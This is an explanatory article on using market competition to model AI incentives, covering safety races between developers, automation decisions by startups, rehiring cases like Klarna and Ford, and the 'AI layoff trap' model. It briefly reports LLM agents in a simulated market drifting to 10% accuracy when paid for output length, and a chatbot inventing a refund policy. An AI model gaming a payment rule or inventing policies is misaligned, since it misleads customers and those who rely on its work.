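# Market competition between firms as a model for AI incentives and AI safety

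## What it means to model AI incentives on a market between firms

Market competition is rivalry between firms that sell similar products to the same buyers. Economists since Adam Smith have used it to explain why firms keep prices down and improve what they sell, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed much of their reasoning. They use it to guess which companies will automate work and how much those companies will spend on preventing accidents. They also use it to ask whether rivalry pushes the developers of the most capable AI systems into risks that they would jointly prefer to avoid. The model consists of a few firms, each of which seeks its own profit and knows that the others do too. Its predictions depend a good deal on details such as who pays when a product fails.

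### How a market disciplines a firm

A firm that charges more than its rivals for the same thing, or sells something worse at the same price, loses buyers. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, businesses pick whichever mix of people and machines they believe is cheapest, and demand moves towards the firms that produce at lower cost. If all the established firms do badly, a newcomer can enter and take their customers. A firm that keeps losing money eventually closes. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, call this a Darwinian process, in which productive firms grow and inefficient ones "shrink and die". Fear of bankruptcy gives managers a reason to try harder, but the process would work without it, because firms that chose badly would still close.

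A firm with good intentions still has to compete for customers. In *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, Rose (2019) imagined founding a car company out of worry that American cars were unsafe. However safe the new car was, it would change little if few people bought it. Rose asked how AI developers that set out to build safe systems planned to solve the same problem.

Whether buyers would want the safer car depends on whom the safety protects. Quality is how well a product serves its buyer, and safety is how unlikely it is to harm its buyer or anyone else. The two often go together, as they do in a car whose brakes work. But a product can serve its buyer better while being less safe for others. Driving software that brakes late, for example, gets a delivery company's parcels out faster but puts cyclists in more danger.

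Market discipline protects people only under certain conditions, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that AI meets them. One condition is that buyers can judge what they are buying. Airline passengers cannot inspect flight software, and buyers of AI are in a similar position, because even specialists struggle to explain the decisions of a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer). A buyer who cannot tell a safe system from a risky one will not pay extra for the safe one. The firm then earns nothing back on its safety investment, meaning the money, time or computing power it spends making a system less likely to cause harm.

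For the market to discourage a harm, the harm also has to fall on someone who is party to the sale. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. External harm is the part of a harm that falls on people other than the firm that caused it. A buyer who suffers external harm can buy from another firm next time, but a pedestrian who isn't a customer has no such option. Liability is the part of a harm that the firm has to pay for. It is limited because no firm can pay out more than it owns, and a failure in software that runs a national power grid could easily cost more than that.

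Finally, people have to be able to undo the mistakes. Buyers learn a lot about safety by seeing which products fail. This is tolerable for toasters but a poor way to learn about an AI system whose first serious failure might be catastrophic, because buyers may never get the chance to apply what they learned.

Many other industries reward speed without an obvious collapse in safety. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why this does not lead them to keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and reputation now make the firms bear most of the cost of their failures. In 2019 they judged that these pressures were weaker for AI.

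Competition can therefore help with one problem and worsen another, and it can have both effects on a single problem. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 firms listed in London and found that patenting first rose and then fell as competition increased, forming an inverted U. Firms level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, while for firms that have fallen behind, competition reduces the reward for catching up. Griffith and Van Reenen, who reviewed later studies from several countries, think the pattern has "held up reasonably well".

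### Three uses of the model

AI enters the market model in three different places, and a conclusion about one of them may not carry over to the others.

Most companies involved with AI adopt it rather than develop it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models competing travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs, but it may give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win sales from its rivals. The model is therefore a counterexample to the assumption that competition always makes products less safe. The result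 covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophic risks.

A much smaller group of companies develops the technology. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two such companies, each of which decides at every moment how fast to advance. If the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies can race, or they can practise pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can match. Whereas the travel agency makes many mistakes that are mostly small, a single mistake by one of these companies can ruin both.

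In the model's third use, AI systems take the place of the firms. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran markets of twenty AI agents that earned an artificial currency by answering arithmetic questions. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one that had an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for the length of the output and ignored errors, accuracy fell to 10%. Nobody told the agents what the market paid for, so they could not have been deliberately aiming for it. Competition here shapes how AI systems behave, and whoever sets the payment rule strongly influences that behavior, intentionally or not.

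### Two firms and one decision about testing

A small table with invented numbers shows how rivalry can leave everyone worse off. Two firms, A and B, sell driving software for delivery vans in a market worth $24 million a year in profit before testing and accident costs. Full testing costs a firm $2 million. A firm that cuts testing saves that money but expects to pay $4 million in damages after crashes. If both firms make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one cuts testing, it releases its software sooner and takes $16 million, which is $4 million more than an even share. That $4 million is its first-mover advantage, the extra profit a firm earns by releasing or finishing before its rivals.

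| Yearly profit in $ million (A, B) | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **A cuts testing** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B tests, A earns $10 million by testing and $12 million by cutting. If B cuts, A earns $6 million by testing and $8 million by cutting. Cutting earns A $2 million more whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both firms therefore cut and earn $8 million each, though each would have earned $10 million if both had tested.

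An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. In this table, the only equilibrium is for both firms to cut testing. The joint-profit optimum is the set of choices that maximises the firms' combined profit. Here, that is for both firms to test, for a total of 20. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. An equilibrium is a race to the bottom when all the rivals take more risk than they would choose together.

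Testing costs less than the damages it prevents, so a firm with no rival would test. Cutting testing is profitable only because it takes $4 million in sales from the other firm. If both firms cut testing, neither takes sales from the other, and both still incur the damages.

The outcome that maximizes the firms' joint profit can still be bad for other people. Suppose that crashes caused by a firm that cuts testing do $10 million of harm a year, and the firm pays $4 million of that. The other $6 million is external harm, borne by cyclists and pedestrians, and the table leaves it out. If the firm had to pay only $1 million, two firms acting as one would also skip the tests, because each would earn $11 million without testing and $10 million with it, so an agreement between them would not protect the cyclists and pedestrians. Prices are a clearer example. A price war hurts the firms that fight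 it but mostly helps their customers, which is why competition law forbids price fixing.

Still, the joint-profit optimum is a useful benchmark because comparing it with the competitive outcome isolates the effect of rivalry. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) use it to study when firms deploy AI. They find that competition can lead firms to release too early, in order to be first, or too late, because each waits to learn from the other's experiments.

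The table leaves out much about real firms, which can test more or less thoroughly, may cut corners without realising it, and often cannot see what a rival has done. Askell and colleagues admit the same about the similar table they use. They also find it implausible that companies care only about profit, because many employees of technology companies have objected to harmful uses of their work. They keep the assumption as a kind of worst case, but warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

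### When restraint is also an equilibrium

Changing one payoff can remove the dilemma. Suppose courts judge negligence by what comparable firms do, so a firm that cuts testing while its rival tests must pay an extra $3 million. Its profit drops from 12 to 9, and the other payoffs stay the same. A now does better by testing if it expects B to test, earning 10 rather than 9, but it still does better by cutting if it expects B to cut, earning 8 rather than 6. Both firms testing is now an equilibrium, and so is both cutting.

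Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. A firm's choice in this game depends on how much it trusts the other. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing earns A an average of 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), and cutting earns it 9*p* + 8(1 − *p*). Testing earns more when *p* is above two thirds. In the original table, testing earned $2 million less than cutting at every value of *p*, so more trust would not have changed A's choice.

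Courts are only one way to change firms' payoffs. Askell and colleagues point out that firms that meet repeatedly can punish each other for cutting corners, and that this threat may turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. OpenAI has described cooperation between developers as taking appropriate safety precautions while they continue to compete, and expects them to do so more readily if they are confident that their competitors will. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the equilibria depend on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium; when it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are; and when it is high, only pacing is.

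## Two startups, one task: hiring people or automating the work

The driving-software firms had to decide how thoroughly to test a product they had already built. A new company must first decide whether to hire people or automate the work. Two hypothetical startups sort repair requests for landlords. When a tenant reports a problem, the startup works out how urgent it is and sends the right tradesperson. The hiring firm employs people to handle these cases, while the automating firm runs an AI system and employs a few engineers to look after it. Both charge landlords the same price. The figures that follow for both firms are invented.

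### What a case costs, and whom

A person at the hiring firm costs $20 a case and gets 2% of cases wrong. The automating firm pays $300,000 a year for engineers and software, however many cases come in, plus $1 a case for computing. Its system gets 5% of cases wrong. A typical error is filing a leaking pipe as a dripping tap. Each error does $1,000 of harm, mostly to the tenant's belongings, and the firm that made it pays 10% of that, or $100. The other $900 is external harm.

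Errors therefore cost the hiring firm an average of $2 a case, which brings its private cost to $22 a case. They cost the automating firm an average of $5 a case, so its private cost is $6 a case plus the fixed $300,000. The automating firm spends $16 less per case than the hiring firm, so it recovers its fixed cost at 300,000 ÷ 16 = 18,750 cases a year. Above that volume, it can undercut the hiring firm and still make money.

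The ranking changes if the calculation includes all the harm, whoever bears it. Each case then costs $20 + $20 = $40 with people and $1 + $50 = $51 with the AI system, even before the fixed cost. Automating therefore has the higher total cost at every volume.

The automating firm could also pay a person to check each decision before a tradesperson sets out. Suppose this costs $5 a case and catches 80% of the errors, leaving errors in 1% of cases.

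| Cost per case | People | AI system | AI system with human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the case | $20 | $1 | $6 |
| Harm the firm pays for | $2 | $5 | $1 |
| Private cost | $22 | $6 | $7 |
| Harm other people bear | $18 | $45 | $9 |
| Full cost | $40 | $51 | $16 |
| Fixed cost per year | none | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The checked system has by far the lowest full cost per case, but the firm has no reason to run it. The check costs $5 per case and saves the firm only $4 in compensation. It prevents $40 of harm, so it pays for itself only if the firm bears more than 12.5% of that harm. At 50,000 cases a year, leaving out the check saves the firm $50,000 and costs other people $1.8 million. Raising the firm's share of the harm from 10% to 13% would change its decision. This is why so many arguments about AI and markets end up being about liability rules.

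The same gap between private and full cost can also lead to too little automation. Above 12,500 cases a year, the checked system costs less than hiring people when all the harm is counted. But a startup with 15,000 cases a year would still hire people, because automation would cost it more, at $26 a case without the check and $27 with it.

The 80% catch rate is probably the least reliable number here, because people who check a system that is usually right may stop looking closely. If they caught only 40% of the errors, the check would pay for itself only if the firm bore at least 25% of the harm.

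### Growth, and errors that nobody reports

If one employee handles 2,500 cases a year, the hiring firm must find and train sixteen more people to grow from 10,000 cases to 50,000, and replace those who leave. The automating firm needs more computing to grow by the same amount. Its private cost per case, including a share of the fixed cost, falls from $36 to $12 over that range, while the hiring firm's stays at $22. The automating firm therefore starts with higher costs per case and has a strong reason to sign up landlords fast, perhaps at a loss.

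Its errors also grow, from 500 a year to 2,500, and they differ in kind from human errors. Employees make mistakes for different reasons, such as being tired or misreading a message, and they rarely all make the same mistake in the same week. An AI system that misjudges a certain phrase may do so in every request that contains it. However, one correction can fix all of those cases at once, which staff training won't do.

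Somebody has to notice the fault first. The landlord buys the service, but the tenant comes home to a wet carpet and may not know that a sorting decision caused the delay. The firm's 10% share could arise because one tenant in ten traces the damage to the startup and wins full compensation, while the other nine get nothing. A firm that counts only successful claims would then put its error rate at 0.5% when the true rate is 5%. Based on that figure, even a manager who cared about tenants would think a human check was a waste of money.

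Customers do sometimes trace an error back to its source. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes how an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the bot, but still had to refund the customer $880. That customer knew what the bot had promised and was willing to pursue a refund.

### Startups that run on AI

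Real startups built around AI do seem to employ fewer people. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) used two samples: startups from the 2020 to 2024 batches of Y Combinator, a programme that funds startups in batches, and American startups that closed their first round of venture funding in the same years. They compared each AI-native firm with startups in the same industry and cohort that were not built around AI. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller and had comparable valuations. Engineers made up a larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower.

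HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* puts the headcount gap at 25% among the nearly 2,900 Y Combinator firms and 12% among the tens of thousands in the wider group. In raw averages, AI startups from Y Combinator had about 13 workers and the others 42. Most of that difference disappears when Kim and Koning compare similar startups, so it must largely reflect the industries and cohorts that AI startups come from.

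Kim and Koning distinguish between giving staff AI tools and building AI into what a firm sells. Job adverts at AI-native firms named coding tools such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot about 2.6 times as often as adverts elsewhere, but mentioning these tools did not predict a smaller staff once Kim and Koning controlled for other differences. Firms that built AI into the product had roughly ten fewer employees than comparable firms. At FazeShift, one of their examples, ten people handle invoicing and collections that would normally take a much larger staff. The automating firm in the repair business is also this kind of company.

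These findings are correlational, as Kim and Koning warn. Founders chose whether to build on AI, and those who did may have been more technical or may have preferred small teams anyway. Equal valuations do not show that the smaller firms produced as much, because valuations reflect investors' expectations, and investors in those years were keen on AI. An AI-native firm also buys a good deal of work from the company that trained its model, whose employees are not included in the startup's headcount.

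*Mapping AI into Production*, an INSEAD working paper, offers stronger evidence of cause and effect from a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group and earned 1.9 times the revenue, with the largest gains among the most successful firms. Their demand for labour did not change, so they grew without hiring in proportion, as the automating firm's cost figures would predict. The experiment varied what the startups knew about AI, not their access to it, so it doesn't show how a fully automated firm would do against a fully staffed one.

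Whether such firms stay small also depends on how much more their customers want to buy, and landlords need only a limited number of pipe repairs. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms made up of human and AI agents. In the model, firms eventually shrink as the AI agents get better at coordinating, because output per agent grows faster than sales.

If AI can replace employees, perhaps it can replace co-founders too. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products and users vote on them. Launches rose by 40% from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, to 2023. By 2025, launches by solo founders had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. The shift was largest in categories where teams had been the norm, such as financial software.

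Among the best-rated products, however, teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%, and the gains went mainly to teams of more than three. Most solo launches were also brief experiments, with 97% receiving no update within a year, though the figure was already 95% before ChatGPT. The ranking measures a product's reception around launch, not its revenue, and larger teams presumably have more friends who will vote for them. Teams had ChatGPT too, so the study provides little evidence about how AI compares with people. It does suggest that having AI did not make additional team members redundant at the top of this market.

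Changes in who founds ordinary companies look much smaller. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) compared new firms in areas with high and low exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. The average executive team in high-exposure areas shrank by about 0.8%, from a base of roughly two people, and the decline was concentrated among small firms.

### Firms that brought people back

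Several large companies have automated work and then gone back to using people. The details are mixed, though newspapers often report these cases as evidence that the automation failed.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person. But Ivanova reports that only two freelance agents had started, and that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left.

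Six months later, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025), Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. He saw no reason to go back to general hiring. Klarna cut its headcount from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025 by not replacing people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. So Klarna had kept the automation and added a human option.

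Outsiders cannot easily tell how much quality had suffered. An analyst quoted by CX Dive said customers complained that the bot gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions. Klarna maintains that customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with a human agent. The savings and satisfaction figures come from the company, which had just listed its shares in New York.

IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, which the bank said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal,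 and the bank restored the jobs in August. In a statement to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", but did not mention call numbers. On either account, the bank misjudged how much work would be left for people, though the bot may have handled its own calls well. The cut was also very small for a large bank.

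Ford's case is the one news reports most often get wrong. The carmaker added 350 veteran engineers over three years, and headlines described them as workers whom AI had failed to replace. Some were former employees and others came from suppliers. Ford says in a statement, printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it added them "through internal promotions or new talent". IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* points out that Ford has never said it dismissed all 350 because of AI.

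Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could feed its design requirements into AI and get a high-quality product. The veterans now run weekly design reviews, train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. Ford has also kept its automated inspection. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a camera system used at 33 plants that alerts an operator when it finds a loose hose or electrical connection.

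The arrangement resembles the third column of the table, in which a human checks the machine's work, and the table helps explain why Ford paid for it. A carmaker that has to repair its own defective cars bears far more of the cost of an error than the repair startup does, and recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, but it also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing in 2023, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the veterans.

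Surveys suggest that such reversals are common, but it is unclear how common. Robert Half, a staffing company, asked about 2,000 American hiring managers whether their organisations had cut a role because of AI and later restored it, and the press widely reported a figure of 32%. One IBTimes UK article gives this as a share of all the managers, and another as a share of those who had cut a job. The first reading would make reversals very common, while the second would mean that about two thirds of the cuts have stood so far. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* says only that "3 in 10 employers" did this.

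The second reading seems more likely. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports that Robert Half's Canadian survey found 34% among employers that had cut jobs. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI* reports that Orgvue, a workforce planning company, found 32% among organisations that had dismissed people because of AI.

Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so the headline calls for some caution. The managers' explanations are more informative. Of those who had restored a role, 40% said it needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, and 38% said they had underestimated the need for human oversight. But 39% cited business growth, as ETV Bharat's *AI के भरोसे कंपनियों ने की छंटनी* (2026) reports. A firm that automates, becomes cheaper, wins customers and then hires again has not necessarily made a mistake.

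Reversals have not stopped companies from cutting jobs. The same article reports that American employers attributed 121,401 announced job cuts to AI between January and October 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. Employers gave these explanations themselves, and blaming AI may be more flattering than admitting to weak sales.

### What employees do without being asked

A firm usually estimates what automation would save from a list of tasks. Employees also do work that isn't on the list, and the hiring firm gets that work as part of the $20 it pays. The automating firm may not learn about this work until it stops getting done.

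An experienced employee knows the context. Someone who has dealt with the same building for years remembers that "the usual smell" in flat 4 turned out to be gas last time. People Matters reports that Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School calls this contextual intelligence and warns companies against funding AI by laying off the people who have it. Some of this knowledge could be stored in a database for the AI system to read, but somebody has to realise that it matters and write it down, ideally before the person who knows it leaves.

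Employees also deal with exceptions. IBM says its human resources assistant resolves 94% of routine queries and the other 6% still need a person. If the repair startup passed 6% of its cases to people at $20 each, the average cost of a case would rise by only $1.20, and automation would keep most of its $16 advantage. Missed exceptions cost more. A small human team is enough if the system reliably flags the cases it can't handle, but if it files a gas leak under "odours" without flagging it, somebody may have to read every case. An engineer who tested Klarna's bot in 2024 found it underwhelming but praised it for not making things up, since it recited the documentation and soon passed the customer on to a person.

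The startups also differ in how easily they can avoid refusals. Suppose a landlord asks the startup to mark every heating complaint as non-urgent, to save on call-out fees. Some employees would refuse, and others would quietly ignore the instruction when a tenant mentioned a baby. An AI system might object too, depending on its training and instructions. But a startup that finds the objections inconvenient can look for a system that objects less, which is faster and less public than replacing a whole staff who object.

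Finally, employees' complaints help others learn about problems. At Commonwealth Bank, staff told the union that calls were increasing. If the bank had automated the entire department, fewer people would have been able to notice, and the remaining managers would have had little reason to publicize the problem. In the repair business, tenants would lose the most if problems went unnoticed or unreported.

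Employees also hide their own mistakes, go along with bad instructions and get bored, so they don't reliably protect the public. The invented 2% error rate already includes some of these failures.

The human check also depends on experience, which Ford's veterans gained over many product cycles. Kim and Koning found fewer entry-level workers in AI-native firms, and a firm that trains no beginners will eventually have to recruit its checkers from firms that do. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that without new recruits "the well simply dries up", and for this reason the company plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026.

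### How much newer systems change the calculation

Most of these cases involve systems that are now old. Klarna's assistant dates from 2024 and the bank's voice bot from 2025, and Ford's disappointment built up over several years. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

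A repair request takes a person less than an hour, so the length of the task is no longer much of an obstacle. The Klarna episode does not show that current systems cannot handle difficult customer enquiries. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a 50% success rate is far below the 98% that the hiring firm's employees achieve. A startup would have to measure the error rate on its own cases, including the rare ones.

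That rate matters more than anything else in the example. Without any check, the AI system's full cost per case is lower than that of people if it errs in fewer than 3.9% of cases. At a 1% error rate, it would be $11, compared with $40 for people. Replacing people would then benefit both tenants and the firm's owners, at least if the 1% rate held for gas leaks as well as dripping taps.

A firm also has less reason to check a better system. At a 1% error rate, the human check would cost $5 per case and prevent $8 of harm, so it would still be worth having. But the firm would have to bear 62.5% of the harm before it would pay for the check, compared with 12.5% at a 5% error rate.

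Falling computing prices would only slightly lower the number of cases at which automation pays. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A drop of that size would cut the automating firm's computing cost from $1 to about 8 cents a case. Its private cost would fall from $6 to $5.08, because the other $5 is compensation for errors, and it would break even at about 17,700 cases instead of 18,750. Cutting the yearly fixed cost of set-up from $300,000 to $100,000 would matter more, because automation would then pay from 6,250 cases, which a much smaller startup could reach.

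Lower prices for the same performance may not lower a firm's bills, since the firm may buy better models or use AI more. Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and then capped what each employee could spend, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*.

Cheap computing could matter most for checking. Suppose a second AI system reviews each decision for 10 cents and catches only 40% of the errors, half as many as the human checker. Even if the firm bears just 10% of the harm, this check saves it $2 a case in compensation, so it would add the check without any change in the law. The full cost would fall from $51 to about $31 a case, which is less than the cost of using people at high volumes but still nearly twice the $16 with a human checker. But the 40% catch rate depends on the second system not misreading the same requests as the first. If both run on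 the same model, they may well miss the same errors, and the startup would again be relying on tenants to discover them.

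## Why rival firms automate more than they would together choose

The repair startups counted wages only as a cost. Wages are also what people spend, so a firm that replaces its staff slightly reduces the income of every other firm that sells to them. If many firms do this at once, they may end up with low costs and too few customers. A firm that hands its management to AI may also outcompete one that keeps people in charge. On both arguments, competition leads firms to automate more than they or their owners would choose together.

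### Laid-off workers buy less

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would keep cutting jobs if they can all see that laid-off workers spend less.

The model has *N* identical firms selling the same product. A person does a task for a wage *w* and an AI system does it for *c*, so automating the task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, automating the next one costs an extra *k*α, where the integration friction *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows.

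Automation also reduces sales. Laid-off workers recover a share η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's product. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the product.

The firms share the sector's sales equally, so a firm that automates one more task loses only ℓ/*N* of its own revenue, and its rivals lose the rest. It keeps automating until the saving, minus its own lost revenue, equals the cost of handing over the next task. That is the point where *s* − ℓ/*N* = *k*α, so the equilibrium rate is

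α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole of ℓ, and the rate would be

α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

Neither rate can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Between those limits, the gap is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of firms.

Suppose *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and *k* = 1. Automating a task saves 0.7 and reduces the sector's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. The table is calculated from the model's equations. Profit is shown as the change from a sector with no automation, and both money columns are per task, in units of the wage for one task.

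| | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Firms choose together | 35% | +0.061 | 0.76 |
| Two rivals | 52.5% | +0.046 | 0.63 |
| Very many rivals | close to 70% | close to 0 | 0.51 |

With very many rivals, each firm replaces about 70% of its staff but earns roughly what it would have earned if no firm had automated. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it would bear the entire loss of sales. Adding competitors therefore makes both workers and owners worse off.

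### Why foresight does not help

The firms in this model know all of the above. A rival's automation lowers a firm's profit by the same amount whatever the firm itself does, so it doesn't affect the firm's best choice. Suppose two firms agree to stop at 35%, which would earn each 0.061. If A breaks the agreement and goes to 52.5%, it earns 0.077 and B earns 0.031. If B then does the same, both earn 0.046. Going to 52.5% is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. Trust could settle the stag hunt between the driving-software firms, but here a firm does better by going to 52.5% even if it trusts its rival to stop at 35%.

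Rival firms lose the most from automating when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose *c* is 0.8 instead of 0.3 and there is no integration friction. Automating a task then saves 0.2 but costs the sector 0.35, so firms deciding together would automate nothing. If two rivals decide separately, each bears only half of that loss, 0.175, which is less than the 0.2 it saves. Both therefore automate everything and end up 0.15 per task worse off than before.

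If AI gets cheaper still, the automation rate that firms choose separately and the rate they would choose together rise equally, so the gap between them stays the same as long as neither has reached its limit. AI that produces more per task widens the gap, because each firm expects to win sales from its rivals by automating faster. When all the firms do this, their market shares don't change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

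### The case for taxing automation

Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated task brings the firms to the joint-profit rate. The tax equals ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), the loss that one automated task imposes on rivals. In the example, it would be 0.175 per task with two firms and nearly 0.35 with very many. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm their choices do to others.

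A universal basic income fails to curb excess automation because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates its next task. It helps people who have lost their jobs, but the extra sales can also attract more firms into the sector, which may increase automation further. Similarly, a tax on profits fails because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still gains most by making that profit as large as possible.

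Retraining narrows the gap because it raises η, but it closes the gap only if laid-off workers recover all their lost income. Giving workers a share of profits also helps a little. Handing over all the profits would lower automation from 52.5% to about 47% with two firms, but would do almost nothing with very many firms, because workers would spend nearly all of that money at other firms.

Firms can benefit from an agreement to limit automation without joining it. If half of a very large number of firms acted as one, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks, while the others would stay near 70% and still get the extra sales. Members would also be tempted to cheat, because rivals can't easily see how much work a firm has automated, and punishing the firm afterwards would not bring the jobs back.

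The finding that only a tax works is limited to these six policies. A subsidy at the same rate for every task that a person still does would have the same effect on the firm's decision, because it would reduce the saving from automation by the same amount. The government would have to pay for the subsidy, whereas it would collect money from the tax. Either policy requires officials to know how many tasks each firm has automated, and a tax in one country could push the automated work abroad.

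### Where the lost spending goes

How much the firms in a sector hurt each other depends on λ, which in turn depends on how broadly the sector is defined. People who sort repair requests spend almost none of their wages on having repair requests sorted. With λ at 0.01 and the other values unchanged, the firms would together choose to automate 69.3% of their tasks, compared with nearly 70% under intense competition. Nearly all the lost spending would have gone to supermarkets, landlords and other businesses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-sector model therefore understates the problem, since layoffs in each sector reduce sales in all the others. That seems right, but it also means that restraint within one industry would achieve very little, and that the argument has to hold for an entire economy, where money that leaves one business often goes to another.

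Customers gain part of what the firms lose in profit, as they do in a price war. In the basic model, the firms produce as much as before and the price falls until everything is sold, so buyers get the same goods for less. The result that workers and owners both lose is about money incomes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, for the case where AI raises output, that such a measure understates what people can buy.

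More of the income goes to the owners, who spend some of it. If they spent half their profits in the sector, two rivals would automate about 47% of their tasks instead of 52.5%. Other people can borrow and spend what the owners save. MacDonell, an economist quoted by Finviz, used this point against predictions that AI would make demand collapse. MacDonell argued that production creates income for someone, who will probably spend or invest it. If spending did fall short, MacDonell added, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, still had room to cut interest rates.

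The June 2026 version of *The AI Layoff Trap* concedes much of this. In an economy without frictions, the extra saving would push interest rates down until other people borrowed and spent it, removing the case for the tax. The paper argues that the loss is real if interest rates are too close to zero to fall much further, or if laid-off workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. The model contains no interest rate, so this part is an argument about what would happen in a larger model.

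*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents a larger model of this kind, in which workers spend everything they earn and owners of capital save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly, so weak spending leads to unemployment as well as lower prices. When AI makes more tasks automatable and the central bank does nothing, income shifts to people who spend less of it. Weak sales then lead firms to cut investment, and output can fall even though productivity has risen.

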